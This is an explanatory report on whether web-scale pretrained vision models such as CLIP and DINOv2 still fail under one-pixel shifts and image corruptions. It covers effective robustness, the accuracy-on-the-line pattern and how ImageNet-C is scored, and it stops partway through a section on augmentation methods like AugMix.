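# Whether web-scale pretrained vision models still fail under small shifts and corruptions

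## The models, the small changes and what counts as a failure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a list of classes, such as "golf ball" or "Tibetan terrier". In the 2010s the best classifiers were neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks did very well on new photographs of the same kind, but they often changed their answer when someone moved the picture by one pixel or blurred it slightly, changes that hardly trouble a person.

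From about 2021, many developers moved to web-scale pretraining, in which they train a general vision model on hundreds of millions to billions of web images before using it for a particular task. Many hoped that so much data would also fix earlier models' failures under small shifts and corruptions. Whether it did depends a lot on the model, the change and the definition of failure.

### Encoders and embeddings

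The core of such a model is an image encoder, a neural network that turns an image's pixels into an embedding, a list of usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Training places the embeddings of images with similar content close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Developers use the embedding for other tasks, often without training the encoder further. If a little blur moves the embedding far enough, it causes errors in all of those tasks.

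This report mostly concerns two ways of training an encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, OpenAI's contrastive image-text model. OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web using 500,000 search queries, keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each training step embeds a batch of 32,768 pairs, computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, and adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of false ones. The only data augmentation, meaning random alteration of the training images, was a random square crop. OpenAI did not deliberately add blur or noise, so CLIP's tolerance of blur most plausibly comes from the web images themselves.

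Later models vary this recipe. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders from Google DeepMind whose loss treats each combination of image and text as a separate yes-or-no problem of whether the two belong together.

In zero-shot classification, a contrastive image-text model classifies pictures without any labelled examples. Its text encoder embeds a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a golf ball." The model then embeds the picture and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. With refined texts, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network of the 2010s trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

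The alternative is a linear probe, which needs labelled examples. One computes the embeddings of the labelled images with the frozen encoder and trains a single linear layer on them. In effect, the layer holds one list of weights per class and predicts the class whose weights best match the embedding. Zero-shot classification works the same way, except that the text encoder supplies the weights. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 percentage points below a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings. A poor zero-shot score can therefore mean that the text encoder supplied poor weights, even though the image embedding held the information needed to tell the classes apart.

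Self-supervised backbones learn from images alone. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, is the one researchers have tested most for small shifts. Its training runs two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same photograph (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023). A small network on top of each copy turns the embedding into a probability distribution over a large set of learned prototypes. Training minimises −Σ p<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>s</sub>, which moves the student's distribution p<sub>s</sub> towards the teacher's p<sub>t</sub>. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. A further loss trains the student to match the teacher's output for parts of the image that are hidden from the student.

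This loss bears directly on small shifts, because two crops that differ by one pixel are an easy case of what it rewards. CLIP's training encourages the same stability only loosely, by requiring different random crops of an image to match the same caption over 32 passes through the data. One might therefore expect DINOv2 to be more stable than CLIP when an image shifts slightly.

### From pixels to patches

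Encoders also differ in how they process the image. A convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, applies the same small filters at every position in the image. If an object moves, the filter responses should move with it, and a final averaging step should cancel the effect of the movement on the output.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which has much less of this built in. It cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels, so a 224 × 224 image with 14-pixel patches becomes 256 patches. (The name ViT-L/14 means a vision transformer of size "Large" with 14-pixel patches.) The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a learned code for its position, and passes the sequence through layers in which every patch can exchange information with every other. It has to learn nearly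 everything about how the patches relate in space from training. When the image shifts sideways by one pixel, each patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so all 256 inputs change, and nothing in the design forces the output to stay the same.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone trailed convolutional networks of similar size by a few percentage points, but outperformed them when the training sets had 14 to 300 million images. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning the assumptions a designer builds into the network. They based this on accuracy on standard tests and did not measure whether the trained transformers had also learned to ignore a shift.

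### The findings of 2018 and 2019

Researchers first raised this question about convolutional networks. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counted how often a network's top answer changed. With ordinary crops, it changed in roughly 5 to 14% of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and moved it there by one pixel, the rate was close to 30% for some networks. They fixed the shift in advance rather than searching for a harmful one.

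They gave two explanations. One is stride, the practice of keeping filter responses only at every second (or fourth, or eighth) position to save computation. With a stride of two, a filter that responds only to an ear exactly at its centre detects ears on even pixels but not odd ones, so moving an ear by one pixel can remove it from the later layers. The strides of successive layers multiply. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, the combined stride is 60, so the design guarantees an unchanged output for only one in 60² = 3,600 possible shifts.

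The other explanation concerns training data, because photographers tend to put the subject, such as a dog's face, in the middle and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss found that random crops during training taught networks to ignore position only in pictures resembling the training set. The chance of a changed answer approached zero for test pictures that closely resembled training pictures, but approached 30% for the least typical ones, even with ordinary crops.

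*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested 12 network designs trained on frames from YouTube videos. The more accurate networks were also steadier, both under small translations and between neighbouring frames. The paper attributes its disagreement with earlier results to the black-border procedure, which produces images unlike anything in training. That explanation seems right but incomplete, and it fits Azulay and Weiss's second explanation rather well.

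The other founding result is about image quality. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. From AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Errors on corrupted images fell too, but corruption still reduced accuracy by about as much. The paper also introduced ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which each frame differs very slightly from the last. When the change was a slight rescaling, ResNet-18's top answer differed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

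### Falling accuracy, changing answers and the worst case

These experiments measure different things, and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images, 84 of them correctly, and someone then moves every image one pixel to the right:

| | Right after the shift | Wrong after the shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the shift | 80 | 4 | 84 |
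| Wrong before the shift | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Average accuracy stays at 84% because four images went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right, so reporting only accuracy would hide these changes.

Consistency is the probability that a model's output stays the same after a randomly chosen small shift. Eight of the 100 images crossed between right and wrong. If two more moved from one wrong label to another, ten answers changed and consistency is 90%. Gu and colleagues used a related measure, the share of initially correct images that stay correct, which here is 80 of 84, or about 95%. They argued that a drop in average accuracy is an uninformative measure for video, because neighbouring frames are equally hard to classify and the average should therefore not fall. On a vehicle whose camera records the same object many times a second, the object's label would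 still change from frame to frame.

Worst-shift robustness is the share of images whose label stays the same under every allowed change. Suppose the allowed changes are all eight one-pixel shifts, including the diagonal ones, and each produces the table above. If the same ten images change label every time, the other 90 keep their label under all eight shifts. But each shift could instead make a different four correct images wrong, 32 in all, while each of the 16 wrong images changes label under at least one shift. Then only 52 images keep their label throughout. An average consistency of 90% is therefore compatible with a worst-shift robustness anywhere from 52% to 90%, and finding the actual figure requires testing every shift.

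Hendrycks and Dietterich gave separate formal definitions of average accuracy under corruption, stability of the prediction, and the worst case among changes within a small size limit. For translations, Shifman and Weiss (2024) report both consistency and the worst case in *Lost in Translation*. They call the worst-case measure "adversarial robustness", though their adversary can only choose among small shifts and cannot design a pattern of pixels to fool the network.

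A program that labels every image "golf ball" has perfect consistency and perfect worst-shift robustness, so these measures are meaningful only alongside accuracy.

### The expectation under test, and three meanings of "scale"

If networks learn to ignore small changes only for pictures like those in training, an obvious remedy is to train them on so many kinds of picture that few are unfamiliar. Web images show dogs at every size and position, and include photos that are badly lit, heavily compressed or blurred by shaky hands. Shifman and Weiss tested this idea and cited researchers who had advanced it. Suriya Gunasekar had suggested that with extremely large datasets robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself", and Radford and colleagues had argued in the CLIP paper that large, task-independent pretraining promotes more robust systems. The CLIP paper discussed robustness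 in general, and its evidence was mostly effective robustness (accuracy on altered test sets beyond what the ordinary test score predicts), so treating its argument as a prediction of stability under one-pixel shifts is a further inference.

There was reason from the start to doubt that web-scale training would fix these failures. When Azulay and Weiss added shrunken and shifted pictures to a small network's training data, its predictions became more stable mainly on pictures altered in the same way, and they saw no sign that it had learned to ignore translation in general. Photographers presumably centre their subjects in web photographs too.

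"Scale" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of training images, their variety, or the size of the model, and the main models combine these differently:

| Model | Training images | Largest vision transformer (parameters) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | about 0.3 billion | Radford and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 1 billion | Tschannen and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | 142 million, selected from 1.2 billion | 1.1 billion | Oquab and colleagues |

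DINOv2 was trained on fewer images than CLIP, although Shifman and Weiss describe it as trained on billions. Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion images, removed near-duplicates, and kept those that resembled images in a set of curated collections. The model still has many parameters, and its training images were chosen for variety.

More images of the same sort may add little. To train DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) selected 1.689 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images, aiming for balanced coverage of visual concepts. In a shortened trial, they compared training on the raw pool with training on their final mixture. Accuracy on iNaturalist 2021, a test of telling species apart, was 70.1% with the raw pool and 87.0% with the mixture. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and places, the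 gain was much smaller, from 70.3% to 72.8%. Variety is probably not the only cause of these gains, since the mixture also contained ImageNet itself and images chosen for their similarity to known datasets.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, came closest to separating the factors. They trained OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, with different model sizes, numbers of distinct images (80 million, 400 million or about 2 billion) and numbers of samples processed in training, counting repeats. For their smaller models, going from 400 million to 2 billion images helped only when they also extended training to 34 billion samples. The source of the data also mattered. With the same ViT-L/14 design, OpenAI's CLIP reached 75.5% on ImageNet after training on 400 million image-text pairs, while OpenCLIP reached 75.2% with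 2 billion.

Early evidence suggested that larger networks can be steadier even without web data. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-P tests, ResNet-50 changed its answers at 58.0% of AlexNet's rate and the much larger ResNeXt-101 at 43.2%, though both were trained only on ImageNet. This complicates comparisons between generations of models. DINOv3 has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2, was trained on about twelve times as many selected images, and uses a different patch size and position encoding. If it proves steadier under blur or small shifts, that result alone would not show which of these changes caused the improvement.

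## CLIP's robustness gains and what caused them

Researchers have worked hardest to separate these causes for CLIP. In 2021, CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models when tested on images from a new source, and much of the hope for web-scale pretraining rests on that result. However, the apparent size of the gain depends on the measure used.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on both familiar and unfamiliar test sets. To tell whether a model handles unfamiliar pictures unusually well, we have to subtract the part of its score that its general accuracy explains. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a standard test set and a shifted one, whose pictures differ in some systematic way. One model scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set,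 while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher score on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 for the first.

They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set. The function β(x) gives the accuracy on the shifted set expected of an ordinary model that scores x on the standard set.

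To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks trained on the usual ImageNet training set without special robustness measures. They converted each network's two accuracies to the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), and fitted a straight line. This gives β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b), where w and b are the line's slope and intercept and expit is the inverse of logit. The logit scale stretches the range near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large on it as a rise from 50% to 55%. For ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the original ImageNet procedure with new photographs, the line's r², the share of the variation it explains, rounds to 1.00.

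Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that ImageNet-trained models usually lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet would therefore score about 69% on ImageNetV2. The baseline β(0.75) for ImageNet-trained models is about 63%, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points. A perfectly robust model would score 75% on both datasets, so CLIP closes about half of the 12-point gap. People score about the same on both.

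A poor model can also have high effective robustness. Suppose an ordinary model scores 75% on the original test set and 63% on the shifted one. If it instead guesses at random on half of the pictures, its scores fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. If the line has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, it predicts only about 25% on the shifted set for a model at 37.5%, so guessing adds about 6 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, which in this example is a loss of 31.5 points.

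### Why models fall on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models to see how general the pattern is. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and its later reproduction CIFAR-10.2, the line had an R² of 0.997. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks. Changing model size, training time or the number of training pictures moved a model along the line but not off it.

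They offer a simple model of why this happens. Picture two classes as clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. For a linear classifier whose boundary lies at distance m from each centre, accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a shift multiply the centres by a, multiply the spread by c, and also push the centres in some random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random push runs almost parallel to the boundary, so its effect on accuracy shrinks roughly as 1/√d. What remains is

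Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁),

a straight line that is the same for every classifier. (Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale much as the logit does.)

The derivation assumes that the classifier is independent of the direction of the push. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data can contain information about the shift, which breaks this assumption and lets a model rise above the line. For example, pretraining on many sketches gives a model information about the shift to a test set of sketches.

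### CLIP's position above the line

Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on seven "natural" shifts, which are datasets of unmodified images. These were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, patterns and other renditions), ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified) and two sets of video frames. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 made, on average, five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet.

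Every zero-shot CLIP model lay well above the line, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy shrank by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern on five of the shifts. Earlier gains were much smaller. Among the accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2, the highest effective robustness was 2.1 points, from a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached about 1.5 points.

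The two video sets come closest to testing small shifts. For each, Radford and colleagues averaged the accuracy on single frames with the accuracy on the worst frame in a neighbourhood of 20. Worst-frame accuracy therefore makes up only one seventh of the overall average, so a large gain on sketches and artworks could hide a small gain in worst-frame accuracy.

CLIP differed from earlier models in its training data, its use of captions and its zero-shot classifier. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, says any of these might be responsible for its robustness gains.

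### What fitting to a task removes

In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on the ImageNet training set, leaving CLIP's encoder unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose pictures most resemble ImageNet's, and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch.

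Most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared with the new classifier, although accuracy on shifted pictures, acc₂, fell only slightly. This happened because acc₁ rose, and the shifted accuracy expected from it, β(acc₁), rose too. The embeddings had not changed, so zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness depends on both the encoder and the text-derived classifier. A classifier trained on the same encoder with labelled data does not automatically have it.

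With 16 labelled pictures per class, the linear probe matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust. Its robustness advantage over ordinary models shrank further as the number of labelled pictures grew.

Fine-tuning, in which developers also adjust the encoder's weights, has a similar effect. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) tracked models during fine-tuning and found that effective robustness fell almost continuously. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but those fine-tuned on wildlife camera pictures did not. One conjecture is that these networks had learned from ImageNet to ignore viewpoint, which varies too little in the wildlife pictures for networks to learn this from them alone.

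One partial remedy is WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) applied it to small CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. Measured against ImageNet accuracy alone, the models' effective robustness averaged −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 points after WiSE-FT.

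Training a model to resist one kind of change can also make it perform worse elsewhere. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares ordinary CLIP with "robust CLIP", a version fine-tuned to resist adversarial patterns of pixels. Robust CLIP did worse in most cases on naturally occurring difficult images.

### Five candidate causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's gains: the size of the training set, the distribution its images came from, the use of language in training, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. They left out the network's design and size because Radford and colleagues had already found that these made no difference to effective robustness.

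Testing the role of language requires training on the same images with and without captions. No suitable dataset existed, so Fang and colleagues built one, called ImageNet-Captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and an older release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to recover each picture's original title, description and tags. After removing pictures outside the standard training set, they had 463,622 images with both a class label and the photographer's own text. The text contained the class name for 94% of these images.

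They then trained a ResNet-50 in two ways, CLIP-style on images and text, and as an ordinary classifier on images and labels. On most of the shifts, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Their ImageNet accuracy differed, at 31.5% for the CLIP-style model and 48.7% for the classifier. When they replaced the captions with short texts such as "A photo of a drake", CLIP-style training reached 50.5%, so the low score came from the messy captions. Starting training with OpenAI's finished text encoder also raised accuracy, but not effective robustness.

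The second main experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this set do lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues tried to match them with almost no language. They started from a vision transformer trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of a picture. To get labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the roughly 1.7 million pictures whose captions matched exactly one class. They then fine-tuned the network on these labels as an ordinary classifier.

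| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels found by text matching | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although the classifier had used captions only to look up words. This seems to be the best evidence in the paper, because the images and shifts are the same and CLIP is robust here. In the ImageNet-Captions experiment, neither model was robust, so that experiment alone could not rule out that language helps when the images are more varied.

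There was little evidence for the remaining two explanations, the prompts and the contrastive loss. In over a hundred trials, Fang and colleagues varied the class names, the number of prompts and their wording, sometimes adding random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing would. As for the loss, networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and related methods had little or no effective robustness.

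They concluded that the training distribution caused almost all of CLIP's robustness gains. Captions matter indirectly, because they let a developer train on varied web images without paying people to label them.

### Whether size is ruled out

Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments for the effect of training set size and ran none of their own. Taori and colleagues had trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second (about 40,000 images), and on subsets with 500, 250 or 125 classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Miller and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-10 with between 1% and 80% of the training images.

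A random subset of ImageNet contains the same kinds of picture as the whole, only fewer of each. But a developer who collects more pictures from the web usually also collects more kinds. OpenAI, for example, capped the number of pairs per search query, so it needed many different queries to reach 400 million pairs. Even with a fixed mixture, the size of a dataset can affect whether it has enough pictures of a rare kind to learn from. If one web picture in 100,000 is a sketch of a dog, a million pictures contain about ten such sketches and 400 million contain about 4,000. Taori and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, noting that their random subsets might not reflect how datasets really grow, and that size might start to matter only beyond the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet.

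Later results suggest that quantity alone does little for effective robustness on web data too. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. When they doubled both amounts, the models stayed on nearly the same line. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 design but different large training sets. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were similar, between 6.3% and 9.5%. On some harder tests with masked images, a model trained on 400 million pairs did better than one trained on the full collection that contained them. The paper concludes that more data without quality control brings minimal benefit. However, the 2022 experiments stop at 30 million pairs and the 2025 comparison starts at about 400 million, so neither covers the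 range in between.

Even if a larger training set does not increase a model's effective robustness, it raises accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift. A CLIP model trained on 15 million pairs gets about 38% on ImageNet, half of what OpenAI's model gets, and also does much worse under shift. For anyone who needs correct answers, this difference in accuracy matters more than 6 points of effective robustness.

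Fang and colleagues showed that YFCC and ImageNet lead to different lines, but they did not measure diversity, so the word "diverse" in their conclusion also needs care. If diversity itself improved robustness, mixing two sources should help, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it did not. Models trained on mixtures of YFCC and LAION fell between the lines for the separate sources, and the line moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. The benefit thus seems to come from particular kinds of picture in the right amounts, and adding a weaker source can reduce the robustness gained from a stronger one. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests CLIP variants on pictures with altered backgrounds, likewise finds that large size alone does not guarantee robustness and that models trained on curated data depend less on the background.

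Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, objected that conclusions from models with 30 or 40% accuracy might not hold for more accurate ones. They built a training set for only 100 ImageNet classes, on which small models can reach high accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled samples was about as accurate under shift as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Once the training sets were large enough, models trained on labels were also more robust than models trained on captions of the same pictures. This supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion about language supervision. It is weaker evidence about dataset size, since 2.4 million samples for 100 classes is about 24,000 per class, many times the number in ImageNet. The training also included random blur, colour changes and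 conversion to greyscale, which OpenAI's did not, so the data were not the only difference between the two models.

### A baseline with two test sets

ImageNet accuracy may be an unfair baseline for judging the robustness of a model that never trained on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models seemed more robust when they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when they replaced ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group does relatively badly on the other's standard test, which lowers its predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy and makes it seem more robust.

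Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once. With accuracies x and y on the two tests, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w<sub>x</sub>·logit(x) + w<sub>y</sub>·logit(y) + b),

a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they trained about 100 models for each comparison, on one dataset, on the other, or on mixtures of the two. The table gives the average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet.

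| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

With both tests in the baseline, the LAION models' advantage vanishes and the YFCC models' advantage nearly does. The plane also predicts much better. For ImageNet-R in the LAION comparison, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. Shi and colleagues then tested the plane on finished OpenCLIP models not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

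They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than ordinary classifiers. Like Fang and colleagues, they trace the difference between models to training data, but the two groups disagree about whether to call that difference robustness. A LAION model that recognises sketches is just as useful under either baseline. But if its accuracy on LAION pictures already predicts its accuracy on sketches, there is no sign that web-scale training gives it a general ability to handle new kinds of pictures. The test pictures may just be less new to it. Direct copies of test pictures in the training data seem too few to explain the gain, but similar pictures might explain it. Taori and colleagues had already warned that web collections may contain renditions that ImageNet lacks.

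The method requires a test set from each model's training distribution, and OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so nobody can apply it directly to the models that Radford and colleagues tested. It also assumes that the line holds. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data together with irrelevant features can break the relation or even reverse it, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse under shift. Web data are noisy, which is a reason to check the fit each time before trusting ρ.

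### Natural shifts and small changes to the image

These results don't show how CLIP behaves when an image is slightly blurred or shifted by a pixel. Taori and colleagues took models that had extra data or special training for robustness and compared their effective robustness to artificial corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24. It was higher for some individual corruptions, such as brightness in one version of the test (0.56), and close to zero for Gaussian noise (random variation added to each pixel).

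For noise, even the baseline is doubtful. On CIFAR-10 images with independent noise in each pixel, Miller and colleagues found that the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under noise had an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as they had expected from their simple model. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance under plain pixel noise, so a model's height above the line is weak evidence of robustness.

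Differences between neighbouring video frames are closer to small shifts, and more training data rarely helped with them. In the study by Taori and colleagues, only one of the 30 models trained on much more data combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness to the worst nearby frame. That model, Google's NoisyStudent, was trained with 300 million extra images, but its method of training on its own predictions may have mattered as much as the images. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the two video sets, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points. This means they were more robust than their low accuracy predicted but still made more errors on the worst frames than ordinary networks.

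CLIP training does not necessarily make a model more robust to noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares eight sets of pretrained weights for the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Under Gaussian noise, the CLIP-trained versions tended to rank below those trained on labelled images. The paper traces the difference mainly to preprocessing, the step that rescales pixel values before they enter the network. OpenAI's models use their own rescaling constants, and the CLIP models became more robust when the researchers substituted another common set. At least part of the weakness therefore came from the preprocessing constants, which training on more web data would not have changed.

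## Scores on the standard corruption benchmark, from heavy augmentation to DINOv3

ImageNet-C tests models on 15 image corruptions, including Gaussian noise, and is the basis for most published claims that a model is robust to noise, blur or bad weather. Scores have improved greatly since 2019, partly from heavy augmentation of the training images and partly from web-scale backbones. Most comparisons between models change several things at once.

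### How ImageNet-C scores a model

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by running software over ImageNet's validation pictures. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

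With five strengths each, this makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object that a change in brightness would leave visible. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the network from 2012. If E<sub>s,c</sub> is the model's error rate under corruption c at strength s, and A<sub>s,c</sub> is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

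CE<sub>c</sub> = (E<sub>1,c</sub> + … + E<sub>5,c</sub>) / (A<sub>1,c</sub> + … + A<sub>5,c</sub>).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE<sub>c</sub> values. Researchers usually give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

Here is the calculation for Gaussian noise, with invented error rates:

| Error rate at strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
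|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 75% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 440 |
| Newer network | 45% | 58% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 352 |

The corruption error is 352/440, or 80%, which is also ResNet-50's real score on Gaussian noise. In this example the newer network still gets about 70% of the noisy pictures wrong, so a network can score well below 100 and be very inaccurate.

A network can also score below 100 because it makes fewer errors on clean pictures. To separate this effect from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rate at each strength before dividing. With the clean error rates of ResNet-50 (23.9%) and AlexNet (43.5%), the newer network in the example has a relative corruption error of (352 − 119.5)/(440 − 217.5), or about 104%. Noise reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces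 AlexNet's, even though the newer network makes fewer errors at every strength.

The average also obscures large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7, but its scores range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, and ResNet-50 scores between 80 and 83 on them. A training method that lowered only these three scores to 50 would reduce mCE to about 70.4 without improving results on blur, fog or any other corruption.

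Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG artifacts. A researcher who adds the noise in memory, without saving to JPEG, is running a slightly different test. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers have used different pipelines for ImageNet-C. It also reports a plain average of the error rates alongside mCE, and the two are easy to confuse.

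### Heavy augmentation

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure how models cope with corruptions not seen in training. They therefore discouraged training on its corruptions, but allowed other distortions and any additional training data. Earlier researchers had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily cope with others, which gave Hendrycks and Dietterich reason to expect little from training on individual corruptions.

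Developers responded with augmentation schemes that produced much more varied distortions. *AugMix* (2019), by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, runs each training picture through three chains, each made of one to three randomly chosen simple operations such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels. It then blends the three results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original picture. The blending keeps the picture recognisable while producing many different distortions. *AugMix* leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness.

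AugMix also adds a term to the loss. The network classifies the original picture and two altered versions, which gives three probability distributions p, p₁ and p₂ over the classes. With M as their average, the added term is proportional to

JS = ⅓ [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The term is zero when the three predictions agree. The network therefore has to give similar answers for all three versions, as well as the right answer for the original.

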